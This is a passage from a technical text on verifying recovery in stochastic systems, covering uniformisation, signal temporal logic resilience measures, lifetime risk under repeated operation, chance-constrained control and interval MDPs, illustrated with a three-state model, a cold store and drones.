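Suppose the three-state system moves from Degraded to Safe at a rate of 0.60 per hour and to Lost at 0.01 per hour. With q = 1 tick per hour, each tick has the same transition probabilities as one repair step. The system returns within three steps with probability 0.925, but within three hours with probability only 0.826. Three hours contain three ticks on average but none in 5% of cases, and extra ticks raise the probability of return less than missing ticks lower it. The probability of eventual return is 0.984 in both models because it doesn't depend on when the ticks occur.

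Uniformisation has a dependable stopping rule, unlike the usual form of value iteration. No x_n exceeds 1, so dropping the terms with n above 10 changes the answer by at most the probability of more than 10 ticks, which is 0.0003 here. The amount of computation grows with qt. Checking a one-day deadline takes about 86 million ticks in a model where something happens a thousand times a second.

For a time window such as "between 2 and 8 hours from now", *Fluid Model Checking* (2012) describes how to split the calculation into two of this kind, one for the time before the window and one for the window itself. CSL originally also allowed a chain of several "untils", such as "degraded until under repair until safe", with a time window for each change. The efficient method from 2000 handled only one "until" at a time. *Efficient CSL Model Checking Using Stratification* (Zhang, Jansen and colleagues,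 2011) gives a polynomial-time approximation for formulas with several.

The exponential distribution is a strong assumption because it is memoryless. A repair that has already lasted seven hours has a 39% chance of finishing in the next hour, the same as one that has just begun. Real repairs usually make progress, which an engineer can represent by splitting the repair into stages. With four stages that take half an hour each on average, the mean is still 2 hours, but the probability of finishing within 8 hours rises from 0.982 to 0.9999, and the probability of finishing within one hour falls from 0.39 to 0.14. The mean repair time alone doesn't determine whether a deadline is realistic.

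### Signals and their robustness

A limit on a measured quantity, such as a temperature or a distance, often defines the safe set. *Central Limit Model Checking* (2018) adapts CSL to such cases by replacing state labels with conditions on concentrations. The idea comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a language for properties of real-valued signals.

An atomic STL formula has the form μ(ξ(t)) ≥ c, where ξ(t) is the signal's value at time t and μ is a function of that value. STL combines such formulas with "not", "and" and "until", and each temporal operator has a time interval. F[0,4] φ means φ holds at some point in the next 4 time units, and G[0,4] φ means φ holds throughout that time.

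STL also assigns each formula a number, its robustness, which measures how far the signal is from changing the verdict:

- For μ(ξ(t)) ≥ c, the robustness is μ(ξ(t)) − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" and "always" take the minimum.
- "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum.

A positive value means that the signal satisfies the formula. Consider a cold store that must stay at or below 5 °C, with one reading per hour:

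| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robustness of "at most 5 °C" | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

From hour 1, the formula "at most 5 °C at some point in the next 4 hours" has robustness 2, the largest value of 5 minus the temperature between hour 1 and hour 5. The formula would still hold if every reading were up to 2 degrees higher. This margin is in degrees rather than hours, so a store that cools to 3 °C at once gets the same value as one that does so just before the deadline.

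### Returning and staying safe

The cold store also shows a weakness of the deadline. It returned to range at hour 3, two hours after leaving, and left again at hour 4. A specification with only a deadline accepts this, and would accept a system that fails again immediately after every return.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore combine two requirements. The system must recover within time α, which they call recoverability, and then stay safe for time β, which they call durability:

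R_α,β(φ) = ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

Here φ is the property to restore. A similar formula, F[0,α] G[0,β) φ, expresses stability, or "eventually stable", and is satisfied by any return to φ within the deadline that lasts long enough. Only the first return counts for the resilience formula, because φ must be false at every moment before it.

The two formulas give different results for the cold store when the starting point is hour 1, α = 4 and β = 3. The stability formula holds because the temperature returns to range at hour 5, exactly at the deadline, and stays there for hours 5, 6 and 7. The resilience formula fails because the first return, at hour 3, lasts only one hour. Which formula is better depends on what people do when the system returns. If the staff put the vaccines back as soon as the temperature is in range, a false recovery does harm, so the resilience formula is better because it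 judges the first return. If a brief dip below the limit has no consequences, the stability formula is fairer.

Chen and colleagues chose the first return so that they could measure it without ambiguity. Let t_rec be the time until φ first holds and t_dur the time for which it then keeps holding. The value of the formula is the pair

(α − t_rec, t_dur − β).

The first number is how early the system recovered, and the second is how much longer than required it stayed safe. For the cold store the pair is (4 − 2, 1 − 3) = (2, −2), so it recovered two hours early but stayed safe for two hours less than required.

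Chen and colleagues rank pairs first by the sum of the signs of their two numbers. They break ties with the usual ordering, in which one pair ranks above another only if it is at least as good in both numbers and better in one. The usual ordering alone would leave (−2, 3) and (1, 1) incomparable, although only the second meets both bounds. Even with the signs compared first, (2, 5) and (3, 3) remain incomparable, so the value of a compound formula can be a set of several pairs.

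A pair with mixed signs can be hard to interpret in a compound formula. If a formula has the value (2, −2), its negation has the value (−2, 2), which also has mixed signs, although one of the two formulas is true and the other false. The soundness theorem therefore does not determine whether a formula with such a value holds, and an engineer has to check this separately.

### Durability in the three-state model

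Suppose the three-state system has just entered Degraded and always repairs, with α = 4 and β = 24. It returns to Safe within 4 steps with probability 0.961, and must then be there at 24 consecutive time points. The first is the moment of return, so the system must go 23 more steps without a fault, which has probability 0.99²³ ≈ 0.794. The chance of a new fault doesn't depend on how the system got back, so the probability of meeting both requirements is 0.961 × 0.794 ≈ 0.763.

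No recovery policy can raise this probability above 0.794, because durability depends on what happens in Safe. Instant and certain recovery would add only three percentage points. Halving the chance of a fault during ordinary work, from 0.01 to 0.005 per step, would raise the probability to 0.856. If Safe led straight back to Degraded at every step, the probability of returning within the deadline would still be 0.961, but the probability of meeting both requirements would be 0.

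PCTL cannot express the joint requirement directly, because every temporal operator must have its own probability bound. The nested formula P≥0.95 [F≤4 P≥0.75 [G≤23 safe]] is true in Degraded under repair, although the system meets both requirements with probability only 0.763. To check the joint probability, an engineer can add a counter of consecutive safe steps to the state and compute the probability that the counter reaches 24 on the first return.

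### A drone and a flock

Chen and colleagues tested their formula on two simulations. In the first, a drone delivers packages to two rooftops on a 130-second flight. It has to stay at least 1.5 metres from the buildings, but its load makes it spiral on the way up and it repeatedly comes too close. Both α and β were 4 seconds.

The result depends on where "always" appears in the formula. If the property to restore is "no breach from now on", the drone recovers only after its last breach, at 77.3 seconds, and is 73.3 seconds late. If the resilience formula applies to the distance rule at every moment of the flight, the worst breach lasts 0.25 seconds past the deadline, and 9.8 safe seconds follow it. An engineer interested in individual breaches would want the second version.

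However, that version has a flaw of its own. The drone never broke its height limit, yet its worst value for that rule is (4, −4). This value comes from the last time point, where the recording ends and no time remains in which to stay safe. A similar problem arises just before any new departure from the safe set. At hour 0 the cold store is in range but about to leave it, so its durability is one hour and the formula fails there, however good the later recovery is. To judge excursions alone, the engineer can apply the formula only at the moments when one begins:

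G_I [ (φ ∧ F[1,1] ¬φ) → F[1,1] R_α,β(φ) ]

At every moment in the interval I, if φ holds but fails at the next time point, the resilience formula must hold from that next point.

The second simulation has 30 artificial birds that try to form a flock and stay connected. During three periods of 50 seconds, random displacements of up to 20 metres affected 20 of them. The bounds on recovery time and durability were both 30 seconds. In the worst case for connectedness, measured from 130.2 seconds, the flock took 72.7 seconds to reconnect and stayed connected for 47.2 seconds. It broke apart at about 250 seconds, just as the next round of displacements began, so the measured durability depends as much on the timing of the disturbances as on the flock itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that the flocking model is resilient. The flock did re-form after every disturbance, but the worst recoveries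 missed the 30-second deadline by 19 to 43 seconds.

### Choosing between speed and durability

A controller can also use the pair as its objective. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) computes all the best trade-offs between recoverability and durability for systems with linear dynamics. The method maximises durability subject to a minimum recoverability, then raises that minimum and solves again, until no faster recovery is possible. Each round is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The controller selects one of the resulting plans, carries out its first step and recalculates.

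In their lane-keeping test, a car outside its lane had to return within 1.8 seconds and remain there for 2.5. None of the best plans at the start met both bounds:

| Plan | Time to return | Time in the lane afterwards | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | (−0.2, 1.5) |
| intermediate | 1.7 s | 0.3 s | (0.1, −2.2) |
| aggressive | 1.6 s | 0.2 s | (0.2, −2.3) |

Under the ordering, all three are equally resilient because each meets one bound and misses the other. This seems wrong for a car, since the aggressive plan saves 0.4 seconds but then overshoots out of the lane almost at once. Picking the plan closest to the ideal pair gave the cautious one. The second test, with two delivery robots that had to recharge, also had no initial plan that met both bounds. Decisions took an average of 78 milliseconds for the car and 11.5 seconds for the robots.

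Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, replace time with distance, so recoverability is the distance to a place where the property holds, and "persistency" is how far a traveller can then continue through such places. In their example, a solar-powered rover can drive 7 km to a charging point and then 17 km between charging points, or 8 km and then 27 km. They also apply these measures to ten linked power grids and to bike-sharing stations in Melbourne, half of which they emptied at random. From one empty station, the best route reaches a bike after 744 metres and then passes stocked stations for 5.9 km. The maps are static, so the calculation doesn't account for bikes being taken before the traveller arrives.

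### Attaching a probability to a signal formula

None of these studies assigns a probability to recovery. In a stochastic system, only some trajectories satisfy an STL formula, so the natural requirement is Pr(ξ satisfies R_α,β(φ)) ≥ p. How an engineer can establish this bound depends on what they know about the disturbances.

A planner that knows the error distribution can use chance constraints, which limit the probability of violating a condition. A common approach divides the permitted risk among the time points. For example, to stay within a limit at 24 time points with a total risk of at most 0.05, a planner can allow a risk of about 0.002 at each. If the errors are Gaussian, the planned signal must stay at least 2.87 standard deviations from the limit, compared with 1.64 for a single time point. This is safe but cautious, because adding the risks counts a trajectory more than once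 if it violates the limit at several points. The result also depends on the assumed distribution being accurate, and the Gaussian assumption is least reliable for the large disturbances that matter most.

An engineer with a simulator can instead sample trajectories and count how many satisfy the formula. About 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however complicated the system is. For chains with unboundedly many states, *Probabilistic Model Checking for Continuous Time Markov Chains via Sequential Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes simulation as computationally intensive but the only existing way to estimate time-bounded probabilities. Sampling requires an accurate simulator and a fixed policy. Checking a very high threshold also takes many runs. For example, 3,000 runs without a failure show only that the probability of failure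 is below about 0.001, with 95% confidence.

Conformal prediction needs only comparable past cases, not a known distribution or a simulator. If a plant has logged 99 recoveries, the next one will take no longer than the 95th shortest with probability at least 0.95, because it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The same method can give a lower bound on robustness. The engineer records how much earlier predictions overestimated the robustness, selects a high value among these errors to match the chosen probability (for example, the 95th smallest of 99 for 0.95), and subtracts it from the new prediction. If the result is positive, the signal will satisfy the formula with at least the chosen probability.

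The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. A new controller or a new kind of fault breaks this assumption, as does a log that omits recoveries that never finished. The engineer should include those recoveries as infinitely long. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even if the plant never recovers by the deadline from its rarest type of fault.

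### When the clock starts

An 8-hour deadline can start at the fault, at its detection, or at the order to recover. Suppose detection time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 hour, approval of the repair takes exactly 2 hours, and the repair rate is 0.5 per hour, as above.

| The clock starts at | Probability of return within 8 hours |
|---|---|
| the order to recover | 0.982 |
| detection | 0.950 |
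| the fault | 0.903 |

The same plant misses its deadline in about 2% or about 10% of cases, depending on when the clock starts, which the formula F≤8 safe does not specify. If the deadline exists to limit harm, the clock should start at the fault, since harm can occur before anyone notices. Starting it at the order is reasonable for judging a repair crew. The same question arises for recovery time objectives, the deadlines that companies set for restoring a service. Starting the clock at detection also rewards poor monitoring, because the clock never starts for a fault that nobody notices. Zhang and colleagues mention one measure of recovery from attacks, which assumes that an attack is discovered within a fixed time. Such a measure needs a separate bound on the probability that discovery takes longer.

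The resilience formula measures recovery time from whatever time the engineer evaluates it. If the engineer evaluates it halfway through an excursion, it counts only the time that remains. Even an evaluation at the start of the excursion omits any delay between the fault and the first violation, such as the hour a cold store stays cold after its compressor breaks.

Measured signals also have gaps between samples. Chen and colleagues assume that the signal stays constant during each gap, so a violation that begins and ends within one doesn't count. In the continuous version of the three-state model, with rates of 0.60 and 0.01 per hour, about a quarter of all excursions would be missing from an hourly log. Durability estimated from the log would therefore be too high, and the recorded recoveries would be longer than average.

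More frequent sampling reduces the problem, and a limit on how fast the signal can change can remove it. If the cold store's temperature can change by at most 2 °C per hour, then between hourly readings it is never more than 1 °C above the nearer reading. Readings of at most 4 °C therefore guarantee that it stayed at or below 5 °C throughout. A robustness of at least 1 at every reading rules out a violation between readings, but a robustness that is merely positive does not.

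## Recovery thresholds under indefinite operation

A recovery threshold usually covers a single action or excursion, but a system may act millions of times. Its lifetime risk, the probability that it ever enters a lost state, can be high even if every recovery meets a strict threshold.

### From one action to a lifetime

Suppose each action loses the system with probability ε, given that the system has survived so far. It then survives n actions with probability (1 − ε)^n, so

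lifetime risk over n actions = 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.0001, the risk is about 1% over 100 actions, 63% over 10,000 and 99.995% over 100,000. Keeping the risk to at most 1% over a lifetime of a million actions requires an ε of about one in a hundred million.

This formula assumes that the risk is ε at every action, whatever happened before. The union bound needs no such assumption. It relies only on the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If action k loses the system with probability ε_k, then

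lifetime risk ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_n.

The bound is close to the exact probability when the risks are independent and their sum is small. For a million actions, each with a risk of one in a hundred million, the bound is 1% and the exact figure is 0.995%. For 10,000 actions, each with a risk of one in 10,000, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed it.

Lifetime risk can be much lower when failures are dependent than when they are independent. Suppose one machine in 10,000 has a bad valve that would fail on any action, and the others never fail. Each action, considered alone, has a failure probability of 0.0001. The probability of failure over the whole lifetime is also 0.0001, because a machine that survives its first action has a good valve. Risk compounds only if some of it remains after the system survives an action. A check before each action measures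 this remaining risk because it starts from the current state.

A threshold only sets an upper limit on risk, so a system that meets it may be much safer than required. Under indefinite operation, loss is certain if the risk per action, given survival so far, never falls below some fixed positive number.

### Certain loss at a threshold of 0.98

In the three-state model under repair, each excursion ends in Lost with probability 1/61, so the system meets a recovery threshold of 0.98 but lasts only 61 excursions on average. It spends an average of 100 steps in Safe before each excursion, and the excursion takes another 1.64 steps on average. Its mean lifetime is therefore 61 × 101.64 = 6,200 steps. Half of these systems are lost by the end of their 42nd excursion, and all are eventually lost.

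Suppose a monitor recalculates the probability of return at every decision and permits repair whenever the result is at least 0.98. The result depends only on the current state, so it is 0.984 in both the first excursion and the sixtieth. The monitor therefore approves every repair, including the one that puts the system in Lost, and a check first fails only after that. Each approval is correct for its own excursion, but the monitor does not account for the risk already taken or the number of excursions to come.

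Lengthening the window does not help if the window restarts at every step. From Safe or Degraded, the probability of avoiding Lost for the next 100 steps is at least 0.968, so a check with a threshold of 0.96 would also pass until the loss. A lifetime requirement has to cover the whole run, as in P≥0.9 [G ¬lost]. This formula is false under repair, where the probability of never reaching Lost is 0, and true under restore, where it is 1.

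The result of a check also depends on the unit over which risk is measured. Under repair, the risk of loss is 0.01 per attempt, 0.016 per excursion and 0.00016 per step, so a limit of 0.01 is met per attempt but not per excursion. A limit per action can also be met by splitting the action into stages. An operation with a 3% risk of loss would break a 1% limit, but the same operation divided into four stages of 0.76% each would pass, with no change in the total risk.

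### When a system can last forever

General results show why the system is eventually lost under repair but never under restore. Tkachev and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state, then either a compact set (in ordinary space, one that is closed and bounded) contains an absorbing subset, or the probability of staying in the set forever is 0 from every starting state.

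Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a sharper version for systems of the form x(j+1) = f(x(j), d(j)), where d(j) is a random disturbance. Their conditions are:

- The function f is continuous.
- The disturbances are independent and all have the same distribution.
- They take values only in a compact set D, and every neighbourhood of every point of D has positive probability.
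- The safe set X is compact.

Under these conditions, two statements are equivalent:

1. X contains a non-empty compact robust invariant set S, meaning that f(x, d) lies in S for every x in S and every d in D.
2. From at least one state in X, the probability of staying in X forever is positive.

Under the conditions on D and f, if the system almost surely never leaves a compact set S, then no disturbance can push it out. If some disturbance d could, then all disturbances close enough to d could too, because f is continuous. Together these disturbances have positive probability, so the system would have a positive chance of leaving S, which contradicts the assumption.

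To apply this idea to recovery, let X be the set of all states that are not lost. In the three-state model, X is {Safe, Degraded}. X is invariant under restore, but under repair it has no invariant subset, because Safe can lead to Degraded and Degraded can lead to Lost. A system with a recovery threshold below 1 can therefore last forever only if it can reach a region from which loss is impossible.

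Wu and colleagues turn the theorem into a method by computing a robust invariant set S, then bounding the probability of reaching S within K steps without leaving X. If each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, the system reaches S with probability at least (1 − ε)^K and faces no further risk once there. Because K counts only the steps needed to reach S, the bound does not shrink as the system keeps running.

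In one example, X is a disc, and the largest robust invariant set covers 10% of it. With ε = 0.03, the method certifies a region covering about 87% of the disc. For one starting state, the guaranteed probability of staying in the disc forever is 0.9409, which is 0.97². An earlier method guarantees only 0.97^K for K steps, which is close to zero beyond 100 steps. The new guarantee weakens for states further from S, and is 0.63 where reaching S may take 15 steps. Because the method works from sampled disturbances, all these figures hold with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

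Such guarantees depend on some risks being exactly zero. Tkachev and Abate take a model in which the system can stay safe forever and add a jump that occurs with probability δ at each step and may land outside the safe set. The one-step probabilities change by an amount proportional to δ, but the best probability of staying safe forever falls from 1 to 0 for any positive δ.

The change over a limited period is much smaller. If each restore attempt had a one-in-a-billion chance of wrecking the system, the system would certainly be lost eventually, but only after 11 billion steps on average. Over a million steps, the risk would be about 1 in 11,000. A lifetime figure is therefore much more dependable if it comes with a stated period.

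### Bounds that weaken with time

In systems with continuous states, the exact probability of leaving a set within K steps is often too hard to compute. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, bound it with a safety margin h(x), which is zero or more inside the set and negative outside. Suppose the margin never exceeds B and shrinks by at most c per step on average. The quantity

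W_k = B − h(x_k) + c(K − k)

is then never negative over the K steps as long as the margin stays at or below B, and its expected value never rises. Mathematicians call such a process a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever exceeds a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. If the system leaves the set, W exceeds B, so

Pr(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h(x₀) − cK)/B.

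The bound rises with each step and reaches 1 when K = h(x₀)/c. If the margin instead keeps at least a fraction α of its value on average at each step, the bound is 1 − α^K · h(x₀)/B. For a system that starts with the full margin, this is the compounding formula with ε = 1 − α.

Cosner and colleagues propose a different bound, based on Freedman's inequality, which also uses the variance of the margin and the largest unexpected drop possible in one step. Suppose a drone is 5 metres from the nearest wall, in a hall where it can never be more than 10 metres from one. Its margin shrinks by at most 2 centimetres per step on average, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres and no unexpected drop of more than 1 metre.

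| Steps K | Ville bound on a collision | Freedman bound on a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 250 | 1 | 1 |

Freedman's inequality is far better for short flights, but by 250 steps neither bound rules anything out.

The Ville bound stops weakening if c = 0, that is, if the margin never shrinks on average. Where the margin is at its maximum, it cannot grow, so it must stay there with probability 1 to avoid shrinking on average. The states of maximum margin therefore form a set that the system almost surely never leaves, much as in the results on invariant sets. A martingale bound of this kind can give a lasting guarantee only if there are states from which the risk is zero.

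A bound near 1 may be loose, so it does not prove that loss is likely. However, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that unbounded disturbances such as Gaussian noise make departure certain, because one will eventually be large enough to force the system out in a single step.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that a system certain to leave its safe region can still have a positive probability of reaching a target first. They show that one common type of certificate misses such cases because it also requires a positive probability of staying in the region forever. An engineer verifying a single recovery should therefore end the calculation at the moment of return and calculate the lifetime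 risk separately.

### Limits per stage and per mission

A stage-wise chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at each time step, while a mission-wide constraint limits the probability of any violation during the whole mission. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) describes the mission-wide form as arguably more meaningful for tasks such as driving, where the concern is a collision anywhere on the journey. Stage-wise constraints are easier to handle because they do not involve whole trajectories.

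The probability of being outside Safe at a given step can be far lower than the probability of leaving Safe at some point during a run. Under repair, the three-state system has at most a 1.6% probability of being in Degraded at any given step, so it satisfies a stage-wise limit of 2%. Yet it is almost certain to leave Safe at least once in 500 steps.

The gap closes for Lost if the engineer calculates the probability from the start of the mission. The system never leaves Lost, so the probability of being there at step 500 already includes every earlier loss. The gap reopens when a controller recalculates from the current state at each step, because each new calculation leaves out past risks.

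In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first action and plans again at the next step. It is recursively feasible if having a plan that meets the constraints now guarantees that it will have one at the next step. Unbounded noise makes this hard to ensure, because a single disturbance can take the system to a state from which no plan meets the constraints. For mission-wide constraints, *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) still described recursive feasibility as an open problem and offered a tentative solution.

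*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) uses new measurements to update the cost of a plan but not its constraints. The constraints apply to a noise-free predicted trajectory, so if a plan that satisfies them exists at the start, one exists at every later step. The stated probabilities hold given the information available at the start.

Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object that such guarantees lose their value once something has gone wrong. A low probability of a puncture, calculated before the journey, does not help a driver who already has a flat tyre. Their controller plans from the measured state and, if it cannot meet the constraints, enlarges the permitted region as little as possible. They prove that the expected enlargement needed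 tends to zero over time.

A controller should act on the state it measures, but the decision to set out should still use the figure calculated at the start of the journey, because that figure covers everything that might happen on the way. Enlarging the permitted region also raises lifetime risk. Each enlargement accepts states that the original limit excluded, and unless someone tracks the total, the system can go on accepting them indefinitely. The method suits a flat tyre because a driver can fix one, but enlarging the constraints cannot bring a system back from Lost.

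Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, keep the check at each moment but apply it to a long-term probability. This can be the probability of staying safe for a period T, or of recovering within that period, under either the current controller or the best one. The controller may take only actions that keep this probability in the desired range. The check is fast because the probabilities can be computed in advance.

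Such a check limits lifetime risk if the period has a fixed end. Let V be the probability, from the current state, of surviving until the end date. At the end date, V is 1 if the system has survived and 0 if it has been lost, so the expected value of V at that date is the probability of survival. If no action lowers the expected value of V, this probability is at least the value of V at the start. If the end date keeps moving forward, the argument fails, as it did for the moving window of 100 steps.

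### Ways to limit lifetime risk

An owner who can replace a lost machine can treat the replacement cost as the penalty for loss and accept that loss will come eventually. The lifetime risk of losing something irreplaceable needs its own limit.

Suppose the limit is 10%, and the system would prefer to repair because repair is quick.

| Remedy | What the three-state system does | Probability of ever being lost |
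|---|---|---|
| none | repairs every time | 1 |
| lifetime budget | makes ten repair attempts, then always restores | 0.096 |
| tightening threshold | repairs in its first two excursions, then always restores | 0.033 |
| fixed end date | repairs every time and shuts down after 650 steps | 0.099 |
| half as many faults | repairs every time | 1 |
| almost-sure recovery | restores every time | 0 |

A lifetime budget limits the total risk a system may take. Each repair attempt uses 0.01 of the 0.1 budget, and once the budget is used up, the system may take no further risks. The probability of loss equals the expected total of the risks actually taken, so it cannot exceed the budget, even if the system chooses its actions in response to events.

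This requires the system to have something harmless to do once its risk budget is spent. Here it can restore. If repair were its only way back, it would have to stop work early enough to keep a reserve of 1/61 for one last excursion. The budget must also cover the system's whole lifetime, since renewing a 10% budget after each year the system survives permits a 65% risk over ten years. Copies raise the same problem. If a thousand machines have a 10% budget each, a hundred of them may be lost on average.

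A threshold that tightens with each excursion can limit the total risk without a running account of the risk already used. If the limit for excursion k is 0.1/(k(k + 1)), the limits add up to 0.1 over infinitely many excursions. Repair meets the limit in the first two excursions but exceeds it from the third on, so the system uses only a third of the permitted risk. Because the limits depend only on the order of the excursions, an urgent fault late in the system's life gets a stricter limit than a trivial one at the start.

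Tightening thresholds also soon become too strict for real equipment. Suppose the limit on total risk is 1% and restoring after each excursion carries a risk of one in a hundred million. A lifetime budget would allow a million excursions, but the tightening threshold would rule out restoring from the 1,000th excursion onward.

A fixed end date makes the calculation finite, which is often the only option when disturbances are unbounded. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly designs controllers whose guarantee has no time limit when disturbances are bounded, and covers the whole trajectory up to a fixed time when they are unbounded. The drawback of an end date is that the system stops being useful then and must be able to shut down safely. If the operators extend the date or start a successor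 with the same risks, the total risk begins to grow again.

Reducing the number of excursions delays the loss but does not prevent it. Halving the rate of faults in Safe raises the mean lifetime under repair from 6,200 steps to 12,300. Holding the risk to 1% over a million steps by prevention alone would require reducing the fault rate from one in 100 steps to about one in 1.6 million. Prevention is more useful when combined with a budget or an end date, because fewer faults make a given budget last longer and allow a later end date at the same risk.

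Almost-sure recovery is the only remedy in the table that lets the system run indefinitely with no allowance for loss. However, a system that always restores is outside the safe set about 9% of the time, compared with 1.6% under repair. Almost-sure recovery also requires the true risk to be close enough to the modelled risk of zero over the period of interest.

If a slow, harmless action exists, the best choice is usually a lifetime budget with that action as the fallback. Operators can then save the quick, risky repair for faults where delay does real harm.

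### Whether learning solves the problem

If a system makes fewer mistakes as it learns from experience, ε will fall over time. This helps, but the system has a chance of lasting forever only if the sum of all its future risks is finite.

Let ε_k be the probability of loss at action k, given survival until then. The probability of surviving every action is the product (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃)…, which is at most e^(−(ε₁ + ε₂ + …)) because 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). If the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + … is infinite, the product is 0 and loss is certain. If the sum is finite, the risks after some action add up to less than 1, so by the union bound a system that survives that action has a positive chance of never being lost. The system has a positive chance of getting that far if no single action is certain to cause loss.

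The table starts each system at a risk of 1% and lets it learn at different speeds.

| Risk at action k | Lost within 100 actions | Within 10,000 | Within 1 million | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (no learning) | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.01/√k | 17% | 86% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.01/k | 5.1% | 9.3% | 13.4% | 100% |
| 0.01/k² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

In the second and third rows, the risk per action falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent eventual loss. In the third row, the cumulative risk passes 50% only after more than 10²⁹ actions, so the 13.4% figure is more relevant to an operator planning for a million.

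The last row is hard to achieve in practice because some risks, such as metal fatigue and lightning, don't fall as the system gains skill. They keep the risk above some minimum, and any fixed minimum above zero makes the sum infinite. Suppose the system in the three-state model learned to repair well enough to cut its chance of wrecking itself from 0.01 to 0.0001 per attempt, then stopped improving. Its mean lifetime would rise about a hundredfold, to around 610,000 steps, but eventual loss would still be certain.

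Learning helps more if it leads the system to a different action. If a system starts by repairing and later discovers restore, it adds nothing to the sum after it switches, as long as restore is as harmless as the model assumes. But the system has to survive until it discovers restore, and it cannot learn from its own loss because it gets no further attempts.

The sum also runs over actions rather than years. Operators tend to give a reliable system more work, and if its risk per action halves each year while its number of actions doubles, its yearly risk does not fall.

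## Recovery bounds under uncertain transition probabilities

The calculations so far use exact transition probabilities, but an engineer who has watched a few hundred repairs knows only ranges for them. Suppose each repair attempt in the three-state model succeeds with a probability s between 0.5 and 0.7 and loses the system with a probability l between 0.005 and 0.03. Under a policy that always repairs, the system returns with probability s/(s + l), which ranges from 0.943 (when s = 0.5 and l = 0.03) to 0.993 (when s = 0.7 and l = 0.005).

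Every model within the ranges therefore meets a threshold of 0.94, and none meets 0.995. Only some meet 0.98, so the engineer can neither prove nor refute that the system meets it, even though the original estimate of 0.984 does.

Only more data about losses could settle the question. The 0.98 threshold requires l to be at most s/49. If the engineer learned that l is at most 0.01, the worst case would rise to 0.5/0.51, which just passes. Learning that s is exactly 0.7 would raise the worst case only to 0.7/0.73, or 0.959.

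### Finding the worst distribution

An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. For each state and action, the lower bounds must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so that at least one distribution fits. Interval MDPs are a special case of robust MDPs, which allow any set of possible transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a robust MDP as a game between an agent, who chooses the actions, and "nature", an imagined opponent who chooses the probabilities.

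Robust value iteration adds nature's choice to the Bellman equation for the probability of return:

x(s) = max over actions a of [ min over permitted distributions p of Σ p(s′) · x(s′) ]

The inner minimum looks expensive because the permitted distributions can have a huge number of extreme points. In an example by Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, an action with 21 possible successors, each with a probability between 1/22 and 3/22, has about 3.9 million of them. Sorting the successors avoids listing these points:

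1. Order the successors by their current value, lowest first.
2. Give each successor its lower bound. Whatever is missing from a total of 1 is the budget.
3. Go down the list and raise each successor to its upper bound until the budget runs out.

For repair, the probability of staying in Degraded is one minus the sum of the other two probabilities, so it lies between 0.27 and 0.495. The three lower bounds add up to 0.775, which leaves 0.225 to allocate. Of this, 0.025 goes to Lost and the remaining 0.2 goes to Degraded.

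| Successor | Current value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Degraded | x | 0.27 | 0.495 | 0.47 |
| Safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Repeating this step gives 0.5, 0.735, 0.845 and so on, approaching 0.943. Sorting in the opposite order gives the best distribution and leads to 0.993. An engineer who wants to know whether a threshold is proved, refuted or undecided needs both calculations.

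### Ranges that include zero

If each restore attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 and never loses the system, repeated attempts return the system with probability 1 in every permitted model. The mean return time could be anywhere from 5 to 20 steps, so we can't tell whether it meets a limit of 15 steps. If the lower bound for success is 0 instead of 0.05, the permitted models include one in which every attempt fails, and the guaranteed probability of return drops from 1 to 0.

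Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. In a stable model, nature cannot set the probability of a possible transition to zero, so the graph searches that find states where recovery is certain or impossible work exactly as they do in an ordinary MDP. In an unstable model, those searches have to treat nature's choices as adversarial.

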